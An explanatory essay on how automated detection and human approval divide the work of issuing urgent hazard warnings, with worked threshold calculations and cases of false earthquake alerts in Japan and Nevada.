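# Automated monitoring and human judgement in urgent hazard warnings

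## From sensor reading to public warning: the steps and who takes them

An urgent public warning tells people that something dangerous has begun near them, or is about to, and what to do in the time that remains. Governments issue such warnings for earthquakes, tsunamis, tornadoes, floods and missile attacks. All of them depend on instruments and software to detect the danger, and on people to set the rules, check the readings or give the order. How much people do varies widely. On the west coast of the United States, earthquake alerts go out without anyone's approval. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs a system there called ShakeAlert, which detects an earthquake that has already started and estimates its location, size and shaking within seconds, according to the USGS's *Earthquake early warning overview*. A flood alert can take hours longer. Rain and river gauges may show the danger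 building all afternoon, but the alert isn't sent until an official approves it, as in Valencia in October 2024, where it came late. That official may be a duty forecaster, an emergency manager, a politician or anyone else with the authority to issue, hold or cancel a public warning.

Software that sends warnings immediately also sends mistaken ones immediately. A human check, in which an official examines the automated reading before the warning goes out, leaves people less time to respond. The practical question is when this check improves the warning rather than only delaying it.

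### The five steps

Any warning takes five steps, whoever carries them out: measure, interpret, decide, word and send, act.

Instruments do most of the measuring, but people still do some. USGS expects ShakeAlert to have nearly 1,700 sensors when the network is complete. A much smaller system monitors the Illgraben, a Swiss mountain catchment where debris flows run down the stream bed. *Quantifying the effectiveness of early warning systems for natural hazards* (Sättele, Bründl and Straub, 2015) describes the system's three geophones, which detect ground vibration, and two radar devices, which measure the flow's depth. The Swiss avalanche service combines data from about 160 automatic snow and weather stations with reports from human observers.

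The public cannot use a sensor reading until something turns it into a statement about a hazard, such as its location, magnitude or probability. Software that does this is an automated interpreter. In Britain, for example, rain forecasters run a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and a "first-guess" tool counts the results. If 10 of 51 runs show more than 30 mm of rain in a day, the tool puts the chance of that much rain at about 20 per cent. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, in *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings*, object that this treats the model as a perfect copy of the atmosphere. An automated interpreter can therefore be wrong even when all the instruments that supply its data are working.

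To decide whether to warn the public, someone has to compare a magnitude or probability with a rule, or judge whether it is worth an alarm. Economou and colleagues add that not issuing a warning is also a decision. For ShakeAlert, people set the rule in advance and software applies it. Phone apps can alert people who could feel at least weak shaking from an earthquake of magnitude 4.5 or more. An automatic alert therefore depends on human judgement, but not on a judgement about the particular earthquake. At the tsunami warning centres, scientists look at each earthquake's magnitude, location and depth and decide whether to issue a first message, according to *Tsunami Warning Centers*, a page of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The type of that message generally depends on preset criteria, according to training material from the University Corporation for Atmospheric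 Research (UCAR).

Warnings can also be lost in wording and sending, the steps that look clerical. In a tornado warning of 25 May 2026 for part of Okaloosa County, Florida, the National Weather Service (2026) told people to take cover in a basement or an interior room. The message also gave the corner coordinates of the warned area, the storm's direction and speed, and a label showing that the evidence came from radar. Most of this is standard phrasing and machine-readable fields, which software handles well. Delivery, however, can be too slow. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System and the Federal Role* covers the 51 public alerts that ShakeAlert sent between October 2019 and December 2021. Alerts sent over the federal emergency agency's channels often arrived after the intense shaking, with delays of more than five seconds, and some never arrived.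 Alerts sent through phone apps took less than five seconds.

Members of the public take most of the protective action, such as dropping and covering, going down to the basement or driving inland. Some of it is automated. A ShakeAlert message can slow a train or close a valve, and the Illgraben system switches on red lights and sirens at three stations. Basher (2006), in *Global early warning systems for natural hazards*, argued that a sound technical basis is not enough without a strong focus on the people at risk, and the United Nations' usual scheme follows the same thinking. *Early warning systems*, from the German Committee for Disaster Reduction (DKKV), lists the scheme's four elements: hazard assessment and data analysis, monitoring, communication, and the capability to respond. The scheme does not list the decision to warn as a separate element, but it should, because that is the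 step at which a warning is most easily held up until someone acts.

### Four possible outcomes

Once it is clear whether the event happened, a warning system's result falls into one of four categories. A hit is a warning followed by the event. A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen or is far weaker than stated. A missed event is a damaging event with no warning, or with one that came too late to act on. Correct silence, which Sättele and colleagues call "neutral", is no warning and no event.

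*Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) sets out the official targets for tornado warnings. Warnings should cover at least 72 per cent of tornado activity, which the service counts minute by minute along each track, and no more than 71 per cent of warnings should be false alarms. The false alarm figure sounds worse than it is because it divides false alarms by warnings issued and leaves out all the storms for which forecasters rightly issued no warning.

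A hazard can be a missed event for some people and a hit for others. Bewley and colleagues describe a tornado near Dallas on 13 December 2022 that stayed on the ground for 16 minutes, with a warning issued 7 minutes after touchdown. The warning came too late for people in the first stretch of the path, but before the tornado reached those further along. The tornado's average lead time in the official record is 2.65 minutes.

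For this reason Sättele and colleagues judge a system by the harm it prevents. Their measure of effectiveness is

E = 1 − R(w) / R

where R is the expected loss without the warning system and R(w) the expected loss with it. If a system cuts expected deaths from ten to four, E is 0.6. A perfectly accurate alert that arrives too late for anyone to move leaves R(w) equal to R, and E is then zero.

### Four ways to divide the decision

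Software and people can share the decision to warn in four ways, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person on duty does nothing.

- Under automatic issue the warning has already gone. People can only correct or cancel it afterwards. The false earthquake alerts in Nevada and Japan went out like this.
- Under issue unless a person stops it, the software announces what it is about to send and waits a set time. If nobody objects, the warning goes.
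- Under approval the software proposes a warning and holds it. If nobody agrees, the public hears nothing.
- Under advice only, the software offers an estimate and a person builds the warning. If nobody does, there is no draft waiting.

This is a simplified form of a well-known ten-point scale for automating decisions, set out by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the human. Automatic issue sits near level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the person. A limited time to veto is level 6, action on approval is level 5, and advice covers levels 2 to 4. Parasuraman and colleagues also separated four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and argued that designers can automate each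 to a different degree. "Automated" and "manual" are therefore poor labels for a whole warning system. A tsunami centre, for example, has automatic sensors and largely automatic dissemination, with a scientist in between. Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that automation changes the work people do as well as taking over part of it. An official who approves a machine's proposal is doing a different job from one who studies the data and writes the warning.

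Sättele and colleagues start from the hazard and reach a similar division, sorting systems for natural hazards into three classes. Alarm systems are fully automatic and respond to an event already under way, such as the Illgraben system, which has a lead time of 5 to 15 minutes. Warning systems monitor precursors, and when a reading crosses a threshold, the software alerts experts, who decide whether to issue a warning. At Preonzo, also in Switzerland, instruments tracked the movement of an unstable slope and experts estimated from the measurements when it would fail. The authorities had days to act, and they evacuated the factories below before about 300,000 cubic metres of rock came down on 15 May 2012. Forecasting systems are the least automated. Experts study the data at regular intervals, whether or not a reading has crossed a threshold, as the Swiss avalanche service does for its bulletin.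 In the terms used above, an alarm system works by automatic issue, a warning system by approval and a forecasting system on advice only. None of the three classes matches the arrangement in which a warning goes out unless a person stops it.

This classification rests on a rule of thumb that the shorter the lead time, the more automation is used. The rule works for earthquakes and slow rockslides but fits tornadoes badly. Sättele and colleagues count tornadoes among the sudden hazards for which engineers mainly install alarm systems, yet in the United States a forecaster issues every tornado warning, even with only minutes of lead time. The choice must also depend on how far people can trust the automated reading, and a target that tolerates 71 per cent false alarms suggests that radar evidence for a tornado is often ambiguous.

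The division of work between forecasters and software can also change from one storm to the next. *Development of a Human-Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (2018) describes prototype software in which US forecasters worked with automated guidance at four levels of automation.

### How much time there is

Lead time is the time between a warning reaching people and the hazard reaching them. Every step before the warning arrives uses up some of the few minutes or seconds available.

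Earthquakes leave the least time for human judgement. According to the USGS, the damaging waves travel about 2.5 miles a second, so strong shaking reaches a town 50 miles from the epicentre some 20 seconds after the rupture starts. If detection, processing and delivery took 10 of those seconds and a seismologist spent another 15 checking the traces, the alert would arrive after the shaking. ShakeAlert's website gives the typical warning as a few seconds to tens of seconds, depending on distance. Other fields also make an exception to human control when time is short. FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, recommends that people keep the power to override an automated system unless they have too little time to decide.

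For tsunamis, the distance to the source matters most. The US National Academies distinguish near-field tsunamis, whose first waves can come ashore in minutes, from far-field ones, which take hours. NOAA's scientists typically send a first message for US and Canadian coasts within five minutes of the earthquake, and UCAR's *Tsunami Warning Center Reference Guide* calls for about three minutes when the tsunami is local. The centres check sea-level gauges for a tsunami only after sending this message, so on a nearby coast it may be the only message that arrives before the first wave.

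The US National Weather Service has a lead-time target of 13 minutes for tornado warnings, but Bewley and colleagues found that it had consistently fallen short of its lead-time goals since the 2011 fiscal year. Their comparison of two ways of counting implies that recent lead times average about 7 minutes when counted from touchdown and about 8 by the official method. Canada's national weather agency aims to warn at least 10 minutes ahead in 60 per cent of cases, according to the Northern Tornadoes Project's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* (2025).

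The figures for flash floods are old. The National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President’s Budget* (2006) records average lead times of 41, 47 and 54 minutes for the fiscal years 2003 to 2005. The spread around these averages is wide because they include floods for which no warning came, as NOAA's *Severe weather warnings for flash floods* (2024) explains. For missile attack, the lead time can safely be given only to an order of magnitude, since the flight time depends on the launch point and the missile.

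| Hazard | Time available | Source of the figure | Usual division of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | A few seconds to tens of seconds before strong shaking | ShakeAlert | Automatic issue |
| Missile attack | Minutes | Order of magnitude only | Approval |
| Tsunami, near source | Minutes | National Academies | Approval, by preset criteria |
| Tsunami, distant source | Hours | National Academies | Approval, with time to check sea-level gauges |
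| Tornado (US) | Target 13 minutes; recent average about 7 to 8 | Bewley and colleagues; average by arithmetic | Approval by a local forecaster |
| Flash flood (US) | 41 to 54 minutes on average, 2003 to 2005 | National Weather Service | Approval by a forecaster; in some countries a civil official must also consent to the phone alert |

Most of these official figures are measured from when the agency issues the warning. People get less warning than this because delivery takes time, and that delay matters little for a flood but a great deal for an earthquake.

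The figures are also not fixed. *2025 In a Flash* (2025), the yearly report of the US National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL), reports lead times of up to two hours with the laboratory's Warn-on-Forecast model. It says that in March 2025 forecasters in Missouri used the model to alert local first responders more than two hours before a strong tornado. The laboratory is describing its own product, and a call to first responders is not a public warning. Still, two hours would allow time for checks that cannot be done in 8 minutes.

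Practice also matters, and some hazards provide much more of it than others. Graham (2026), in a presentation to state emergency managers, counted 3,014 tornado warnings and 5,230 flash-flood warnings from the National Weather Service in 2025. Each of the service's 122 local offices therefore issued an average of about 25 tornado warnings and 43 flash-flood warnings. An official who must approve a missile alert has no comparable series of real cases to learn from.

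### How a human check can fail

A human check is useful only if the person checking can tell a good reading from a bad one in the time available. Three kinds of failure make this difficult.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated reading without weighing contrary evidence. It can lead people to act on a wrong alert or miss something the machine did not flag. The FAA chapter cautions that users who trust a system highly may overlook its errors.

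Under-reliance, the opposite fault, means discounting a correct automated reading or delaying action on it. A past failure can cause it, and the FAA chapter notes that users find it harder to regain trust after a failure than to form it initially.

In a common-cause failure, one fault makes two safeguards fail at once. For example, faulty sensor data causes a wrong alert, and the person checking the alert sees only that data. The check therefore needs a separate source of evidence, such as a sea-level gauge after an earthquake reading or a spotter's report after a radar signal.

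## When to warn at once and when to check first

Whether a human check is worth the lead time it uses depends on four things that a short calculation can combine: how likely the alarm is to be real, the losses a false alarm would cause, the losses a timely warning would prevent, and how accurate the check is.

### The warning threshold

Suppose an official has to warn or stay silent now, with no chance to learn more. Let p be the probability that the event is coming. Let L be the net loss that a timely warning avoids: the deaths, injuries and damage it prevents, less the cost of the protective action. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, such as stopped trains, lost work or a night in a sports hall for nothing. A warning gains L with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is worth issuing when

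pL > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

The right-hand side is the warning threshold. If a timely warning prevents as much harm as a false alarm causes, the threshold is 50 per cent. If it prevents 20 times as much, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5 per cent.

Meteorologists often use a slightly different version, the cost-loss rule. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) illustrates it with Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers who run up the hill for an hour lose $60 of work, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $600 in total. This version counts the $60 cost of acting whether or not there is a wolf, and L is the whole $600 loss, not the net loss. The boy should therefore shout when p, the probability of a wolf, exceeds 60/600, or 10 per cent.

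The two rules agree as long as the two meanings of L are kept separate. In the first formula, L is the villagers' net saving of $540, and 60/(60 + 540) is again 10 per cent. The rules give different answers when a false alarm has an extra cost that a justified warning does not, such as lost trust or an inquiry into who issued it. C in the first formula can include that cost, but the cost-loss rule has no term for it.

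Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Pauker and Kassirer described it in 1975, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. In *How do physicians decide to treat* (2014), Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treatment and H the harm. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10 per cent.

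### Why a warning can be right and probably false

When a hazard is rare, even an accurate automated interpreter can raise far more false alarms than real ones. For example, a hazard might strike a district on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. An interpreter might detect 99 per cent of these events and raise a false alarm on one quiet day in 1,000. Over a million days, the hazard would strike 100 times and the interpreter would detect 99 of those events, but it would also raise about 1,000 false alarms on the 999,900 quiet days. Only 99 of its roughly 1,100 alarms, or about 9 per cent, would be real.

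If C = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is about 5 per cent. Nine per cent is above that, so the official should warn, even though ten out of eleven such warnings will be false. On average, each alarm sent out gains 0.09 × 20 = 1.80 and loses 0.91. The US target for tornado warnings allows 71 per cent to be false alarms. By this reasoning, that isn't obviously too many, because it depends on how much the other 29 per cent save.

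### What a human check is worth

A human check changes the sum in three ways. It stops a share s of the false alarms, it wrongly blocks a share m of the real ones, and it takes a time t. Write L(0) for the net loss avoided if the warning goes at once and L(t) for the net loss avoided if it goes after the check. Without the check, the average alarm is worth

pL(0) − (1 − p)C

With the check, it is worth

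p(1 − m)L(t) − (1 − p)(1 − s)C

Subtracting the first from the second shows that the check pays when

(1 − p)sC > p[L(0) − (1 − m)L(t)]

The left side is the harm avoided when the official stops false alarms. The right side is the value lost when the official blocks some real alarms and delays the rest.

Suppose the official stops 90 per cent of the false alarms and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the real ones. The left side is then 0.91 × 0.9 = 0.82. If the hazard is a river flood several hours away, a ten-minute check might lower the value of a warning only from 20 to 19. The right side is then 0.09 × (20 − 0.95 × 19) = 0.18, and the check is well worth making. If the hazard is an earthquake, the shaking arrives before the official has finished, so L(t) is zero and the right side is 0.09 × 20 = 1.80. The check then does more than twice as much harm as good, even though the official is just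 as accurate.

Even a seismologist who stopped every false alarm and never blocked a real one would save only 0.91 per alarm, against 1.80 lost. When a check uses up the whole lead time, every warning that passes it arrives too late to help. The check can then never do better than switching the alarms off, so if earthquake alarms are worth sending at all, it is better to send them unchecked.

Most hazards fall between the flood and the earthquake. With these figures, the check breaks even when L(t) is about 11.5, so the warning can lose about 43 per cent of its value before checking becomes worse than warning at once. How many minutes that allows depends on how the value falls over time, and the fall may not be steady. A family that needs two minutes to reach the basement loses nothing from a delay until less than two minutes remain, and then loses a great deal.

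The case for checking also depends on how credible the alarm already is. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes two further thresholds that doctors can use when a test is available. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, test if it is between the two, and treat without waiting for a test if it is above the upper one. Applied to the slow flood, this method gives a lower threshold of about 0.6 per cent and an upper one of about 32 per cent, allowing for the harm caused by delay. The official should therefore check an alarm with a 9 per cent chance of being real, but send out one with a 40 per cent chance at once, because delaying or blocking real warnings would do more harm than letting false ones through. For the earthquake, checking is not the best choice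 at any probability.

### Why the check needs its own evidence

*Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* argues that a final test is useful only if its result can move the probability across the threshold for action. A good independent check does this easily. In the example, an official with a separate source of evidence lets through 94 of the 99 real alarms and 100 of the 1,000 false ones. An alarm that passes is real about 48 per cent of the time, up from 9 per cent before the check. An alarm that the official blocks is real only about 0.5 per cent of the time, far below the threshold, so the official is right not to warn.

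Independence here means that, given whether the event is real, the official's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. A common-cause failure breaks this condition, as when the official checks a broken sensor's alarms against the same sensor's trace. If the official now stops only 10 per cent of the false alarms and still blocks 5 per cent of the real ones, an alarm that passes is real 9.5 per cent of the time, half a percentage point more than without the check. The left side of the formula drops to 0.09 while the right side stays at 0.18, so the check is a net loss even for a flood that is hours away.

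Many real checks will be partly independent. If half of the false alarms come from faults in data that the official shares with the software, and the official catches 90 per cent of the other half, then the check catches 45 per cent of all false alarms (s = 0.45) and an alarm that passes is real about 15 per cent of the time. Such a check is still worth making for a slow hazard. A second official looking at the same screen would catch few of the false alarms caused by the shared data, but a telephone call to someone by the river might catch more of them.

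### How low the threshold should be for earthquakes

In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) asked what probability of damage should trigger an earthquake alert. They assumed an ideal system, with instant and perfect knowledge of each earthquake's magnitude and how far the fault had broken. The remaining uncertainty was how hard the ground would shake at the user's location, which typically differs from the predicted value by a factor of about two. They ran the calculation on 10 million simulated earthquakes spread at random, and on 480,000 years of simulated earthquakes for San Francisco, Los Angeles, Sacramento and Bakersfield. The proportions of correct, false and missed alerts were similar across all the simulations.

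The table gives the results for a user who suffers damage when ground acceleration exceeds 20 per cent of gravity, roughly the level of very strong shaking.

| Probability of damage needed for an alert | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% |
| 5% | About 84% (by arithmetic from the paper's cost formula) | 79% |

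A system that sends an alert only when damage is more likely than not would miss 72 per cent of damaging earthquakes, even if it never misjudged a magnitude. This is again because of a base rate, as earthquakes become about ten times more common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. Small earthquakes rarely shake the ground hard, but there are so many that they account for most of the occasions when shaking passes a given level. The system would not send alerts for them because each one, judged in advance, is unlikely to cause damage.

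Minson and colleagues then added costs. For a user whose damage would cost 100 times as much as the protective action, alerting at a probability of 50 per cent removes 28 per cent of the preventable cost. Lowering the threshold to 5 per cent removes 80 per cent, although nearly four in five alerts are then false. Their formula includes the cost of the action for both correct alerts and false alarms, as the cost-loss rule does, so the best threshold for this user would be even lower, at 1 per cent.

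Low alert thresholds suit people who can get under a desk for a few seconds with almost no disruption, but they are a poor choice for a nuclear power station, where an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million. Minson and colleagues also describe a printer who would lose $1,000 if the presses jammed but only $200 by stopping them in time. Even perfect alerts could therefore prevent at most 80 per cent of the printer's loss.

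Lower alert thresholds mean fewer missed events, and Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) found in *The limits of earthquake early warning* that users who accept alerts for weaker shaking also get longer warnings on average. According to PreventionWeb's *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms*, a system that gave a Californian an excellent chance of being warned of the two damaging earthquakes expected in a decade would probably also give four false warnings. Sarah Minson called that "a small price to pay" where the benefit is large.

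The assumption of perfect knowledge is optimistic. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, which simulated the February 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, found errors that an ideal system would not make, such as initially placing an earthquake in the wrong location. With low alerting thresholds, the simulated alerts still gave up to 20 or 30 seconds of warning in some areas of strong to severe shaking. This supports the case for low thresholds but does not establish how much harm a false alert does. *How low should we go when warning for earthquakes?* (2019) points out that the choice of threshold must also allow for undesired responses, and that knowledge of how people react is often anecdotal. A phone alert may prompt someone to duck under a desk, which carries little risk, or to brake hard on a motorway, which can be dangerous.

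### Rain warnings with more than one level

With a day's notice, a forecaster can choose among several levels of warning. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, extended the threshold rule to this case and tested it on rain in Devon, in south-west England. For each forecast, their method calculates the expected loss from a green, yellow, amber or red warning and selects the warning with the lowest. They compared it with the Met Office's first-guess tool, which converts the count of model runs into a colour using a grid of likelihood and impact. The grid contains no explicit figure for the loss from a false alarm or a missed event.

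The researchers estimated their probabilities from 324 twelve-hourly readings in the winter of 2012–13, then issued trial warnings for 278 readings in the following winter. The raw counts of model runs were poor estimates of probability, and in particular they overstated the chance of more than 30 mm of rain. Correcting them against past observations produced warnings with lower total losses, especially for the public.

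The losses mattered at least as much as the probabilities. Economou and colleagues drew up one table of losses for a member of the public and another for a forecaster, whose losses are reputational. Both tables assign a loss of 100 to heavy rain under a green warning. A red warning on a nearly dry day carries a loss of 25 for the member of the public and 70 for the forecaster. If the only warnings were red and green, and the only outcomes were heavy rain and hardly any, the tables would justify a red warning once the probability of heavy rain reached 25 per cent for the public and about 41 per cent for the forecaster.

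With all four colours available, the public's table gave a red warning whenever the most common forecast was above 20 mm, while the forecaster's table never gave one. The Met Office tool gave results much closer to the forecaster's, with a single red warning all winter. In an earlier draft, which used a somewhat different table for householders, Economou and colleagues estimated that the forecaster's rule would leave 25 per cent of heavy rain with a yellow warning at most, compared with 3 per cent under the householder's rule. Both rules gave an amber or red warning in only about 1 per cent of nearly dry periods, so on these estimates the forecaster's caution prevented very few false alarms.

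The trial shows that a rule can favour the forecaster over the public without anyone choosing that, simply because nobody wrote down the consequences. It covered one county and two winters, and the researchers invented both tables, so it does not show what people in Devon want.

Having several warning levels also makes the choice between warning at once and checking first less stark. In the public's table, a yellow warning carries a loss of only 4 and cuts the loss from heavy rain from 100 to 52. If the only possibilities are heavy rain and hardly any, yellow is a better choice than green once the probability of heavy rain reaches about 8 per cent. An official could issue a yellow warning at once and check before raising it to red.

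### Who sets the costs

An official who issues a false alarm gets the blame, while the benefit of a good warning goes mostly to other people. Economou and colleagues warn that forecasters may bias their warnings towards their own interests unless someone defines and publishes the users' losses. They think an agency has a weak basis for its warnings if it cannot put figures on those losses and open them to outside criticism. That seems right, and it applies equally to an automatic system, where engineers or managers have already assigned values to the losses, whether or not they realised it.

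A train operator, a surgeon and a family at home would also each choose a different warning threshold, but a siren can use only one. Economou and colleagues suggest that people could enter their own losses once and then receive tailored warnings by text message. An agency must still choose a single threshold for the general public.

Officials need only a rough estimate of the ratio between the loss a timely warning prevents and the loss a false alarm causes. In the worked example, where an alarm is real 9 per cent of the time, warning is the better choice whenever this ratio is above about ten. Officials can therefore agree to warn even if they disagree about whether the ratio is 20 or 50.

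Besides self-interest, another reason to set the threshold above the calculated figure is that people may stop responding after too many false alarms, which lowers the value of later warnings. Roulston and Smith modelled this by assuming that the share of people who comply equals the threshold, so that a 30 per cent threshold produces 30 per cent compliance. They also assumed that forecasts of every probability were equally common. When protective action was cheap, the best threshold was about 58 per cent, close to the 60 per cent the Met Office then used for its early warnings. They thought that the Met Office's threshold more likely matched a case in which high-probability forecasts were rare and users were very intolerant of false alarms, but in that case raising the threshold saved less than 5 per cent of the expected cost. They describe the link between thresholds and compliance as poorly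 understood, so their model is a weak basis for a threshold of 60 per cent.

### Deaths against disruption

The formula needs C and L in the same units, which is hard to accept when C is lost working hours and L is lives. But any threshold implies an exchange rate between the two. If a timely warning would save ten lives and L is 20 times C, then a false alarm counts as half as bad as a death. Many people would say this gives a false alarm far too much weight.

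If L is 200 instead of 20, the threshold falls to about 0.5 per cent. Checking the slow flood is also no longer worthwhile, assuming the delay still removes a twentieth of the warning's value. The official still prevents 0.82 in losses from false alarms, but the delays and wrongly blocked warnings now cause 1.76 in losses. High stakes, often given as the reason for having a person approve a warning, are a reason in this model only if the person almost never blocks a real one.

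An evacuation can also kill people, so sometimes both warning and waiting risk deaths. Doctors have more experience of weighing such risks. For tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues found that the calculated threshold for treatment was a probability of disease of around 2 to 3 per cent, while most physicians said they would not treat below 20 to 50 per cent. In one of the studies they reviewed, 28 health professionals in Rwanda gave an intuitive threshold of 52.5 per cent. The threshold calculated from their estimates of the separate factors was 2.8 per cent, or 11.9 per cent with cost and regret included. Clinicians seem to count a death from needless treatment as worse than a death from untreated disease.

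Telling people the correct threshold does not make their decisions match it. Djulbegovic and colleagues gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, case descriptions that included the probability above which treatment was justified. More of them chose to treat as the benefit grew relative to the harm, as the threshold formula predicts. But a model that added intuition and regret matched their decisions better than the formula did.

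An official who orders an evacuation may feel the same about a resident who dies on the road. This may be reasonable, as many people believe that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. An agency that holds this view can include the extra weight in C and defend the figure in public. If an official instead applies that weight by instinct during an alarm, nobody can examine it beforehand.

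### When nobody knows the base rate

The 9 per cent in the example depends heavily on the base rate. If the hazard strikes on one day in 20,000 instead of one in 10,000, an alarm is real 4.7 per cent of the time, and the official should stay silent. At one day in 100,000, the figure is 1 per cent. The base rate also affects the design of the software. *When Should the Fire Alarm Go Off*, a forum post, shows that the best trigger level for a given detector depends only on the chance of the event and the relative harm of false alarms and missed events. Engineers who misjudge the base rate will therefore set the trigger at the wrong level.

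The problem is manageable for rain. About 5 per cent of the readings in the first Devon winter, or roughly 16, were in the heaviest category. Economou and colleagues found that uncertainty in their estimates made almost no difference to the warnings.

The decision is harder when the disaster is rare. Suppose a district has kept daily records for 50 years and the event has never happened. By the usual 95 per cent standard, that record is consistent with any rate from zero up to about one day in 6,000. An alarm from the software in the example would be real 14 per cent of the time at the top of this range, nearly three times the threshold, and almost certainly false at the bottom. The official therefore cannot tell from the records which side of the threshold the alarm is on. A Soviet officer faced a problem of this kind in 1983, when a satellite system reported missiles heading for the Soviet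 Union, although no country had ever launched missiles at it.

Base rates also change from day to day. A large earthquake makes another one more likely for a while, and a flood is more likely when the ground is already saturated. If the software uses a long-run average, an official who knows the ground is wet can correct the rate before any alarm sounds. On a day when the base rate is one in 1,000, the alarm in the example is real about half the time. For a slow flood, checking is no longer worthwhile once that chance passes 32 per cent, so the official could decide in advance to issue a warning for any alarm that day without checking first.

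## Earthquake alerts, which are sent without human approval

Earthquakes leave so little time for warning that the public systems in the United States and Japan send alerts automatically. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (联合早报) reported that Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) officials explained in October 2026 that the agency's software calculates and sends alerts without human involvement, using data from stations inside Japan. People still write the software, maintain the stations and cancel alerts that turn out to be wrong. A mistake in the software or in station maintenance can go unnoticed for years, until an unusual signal exposes it.

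### From the first wave to the alert

An earthquake sends out fast P waves, which do little damage, and slower S waves, which bring the strong shaking. P waves travel at about 7 kilometres a second and S waves at about 4. A seismometer near the source picks up the P waves, and its data reach a processing centre before the S waves reach towns further away.

The software first looks for triggers, which are sudden jumps in one station's signal that might be P waves. JMA draws on about 690 of its own instruments and about 970 others, and some of the jumps they record have causes other than ground movement. On 1 August 2016, a power unit failed at a station in Futtsu, near Tokyo, and the software misidentified the jump as a huge earthquake. According to JMA's account (気象庁, 2016), it issued a "forecast" of magnitude 9.1 and shaking of 7, the top of the Japanese intensity scale, which measures how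 hard the ground shakes at a given place. A forecast is a lower grade of message than a public "warning", and JMA issues forecasts even on one station's reading so that factories can stop their machines quickly. Phone apps still passed this one to the public, and it disrupted some trains. JMA sent no cancellation.

The software then decides which triggers belong to the same earthquake, a step called association. On 20 October 2016, a station at Ashikaga, north of Tokyo, picked up some noise just before a magnitude 5.3 earthquake in Chiba. The software treated the two as one event and estimated a magnitude 7.2 earthquake hundreds of kilometres away, in the sea off Mie. JMA published no predicted shaking because the software had put the source 360 km deep (気象庁, 2016), but some private alert companies calculated the shaking from JMA's figures and published it.

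Once it has a group of triggers, the software finds the location that best fits the arrival times, then calculates the magnitude from the size of the waves. A wave of a given size implies a much bigger earthquake if it has travelled a long way, so an error in the location produces an error in the magnitude. On 4 October 2018 the software placed a magnitude 4.6 earthquake about 50 km too far out to sea and estimated its magnitude as 6.7, which corresponds to about 1,400 times as much energy. JMA (気象庁, 2018) warned Tokyo and five neighbouring prefectures. Four of the six, including Tokyo, recorded a shaking intensity of only 1, which people barely notice.

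The software can also get the magnitude wrong when the location is right. In August 2025 two seabed stations recorded values outside their configured range, and the software froze their readings at the last value for several seconds, according to JMA (気象庁, 2025). The software calculates magnitude from how far the ground has moved, which it gets by integrating acceleration twice. If the acceleration is stuck at a value a, the calculated movement grows as ½at², so after four seconds it is 16 times what it was after one. As a result, the software briefly estimated a magnitude 4.6 earthquake as 6.4.

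The software predicts the shaking in each district from the earthquake's location and magnitude. Since March 2018 JMA has combined this with a second method, which predicts a district's shaking from what nearby instruments are already recording. The second method does not use the earthquake's location or magnitude, so a mistaken location does not affect it, but it gives less lead time because the shaking has to be close already.

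The software then compares the prediction with a threshold. JMA issues a public warning if the predicted shaking is "lower 5" or more. Since February 2023, it has also issued warnings when it predicts strong long-period motion, the slow swaying that affects tall buildings. The alert goes out to phones, broadcasters and municipal loudspeakers.

JMA's monthly figures (気象庁) show that a public warning went out 4.3 seconds after the first detection of an earthquake off eastern Hokkaido in October 2025. The warning for a larger earthquake off Sanriku on 20 April 2026 took 19.8 seconds, according to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Earthquake Offshore of Sanriku on April 20*.

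### What a 30-second check would cost

Suppose the nearest station is 20 km from the epicentre and the software needs 4.3 seconds to send an alert once the P waves arrive. The P waves take about 3 seconds to reach the station, so the S waves have travelled about 29 km by the time the alert goes out. Anyone within that distance of the epicentre feels the shaking first. Seismologists call this area the blind zone.

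If a seismologist reviewed the traces for 30 seconds, the S waves would have travelled about 149 km by the time the alert went out, and the blind zone would cover about 27 times the area it does without review. These figures assume a source near the surface and leave out delivery time, which would make both zones larger. The places that lose their warning are also the ones where the shaking is strongest. In a moderate earthquake, hardly anyone beyond 149 km would need a warning.

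It's also unclear which estimate the seismologist would be approving. The software keeps revising its estimate as data arrive from more stations, and it issued 17 forecasts for the August 2025 earthquake. A person who approved the first might approve a figure that the software was about to replace, and waiting for the figures to settle would use up more of the lead time.

### The earthquake in Nevada that did not happen

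On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Alerts went out through the federal Wireless Emergency Alert system, the MyShake app and the alert functions built into phones. Mullin, Swalwell and three other members of Congress (2025) wrote to the USGS that some alerts had reached people in the San Francisco Bay Area, hundreds of miles away. They asked what safeguards the system had and whether it needed more.

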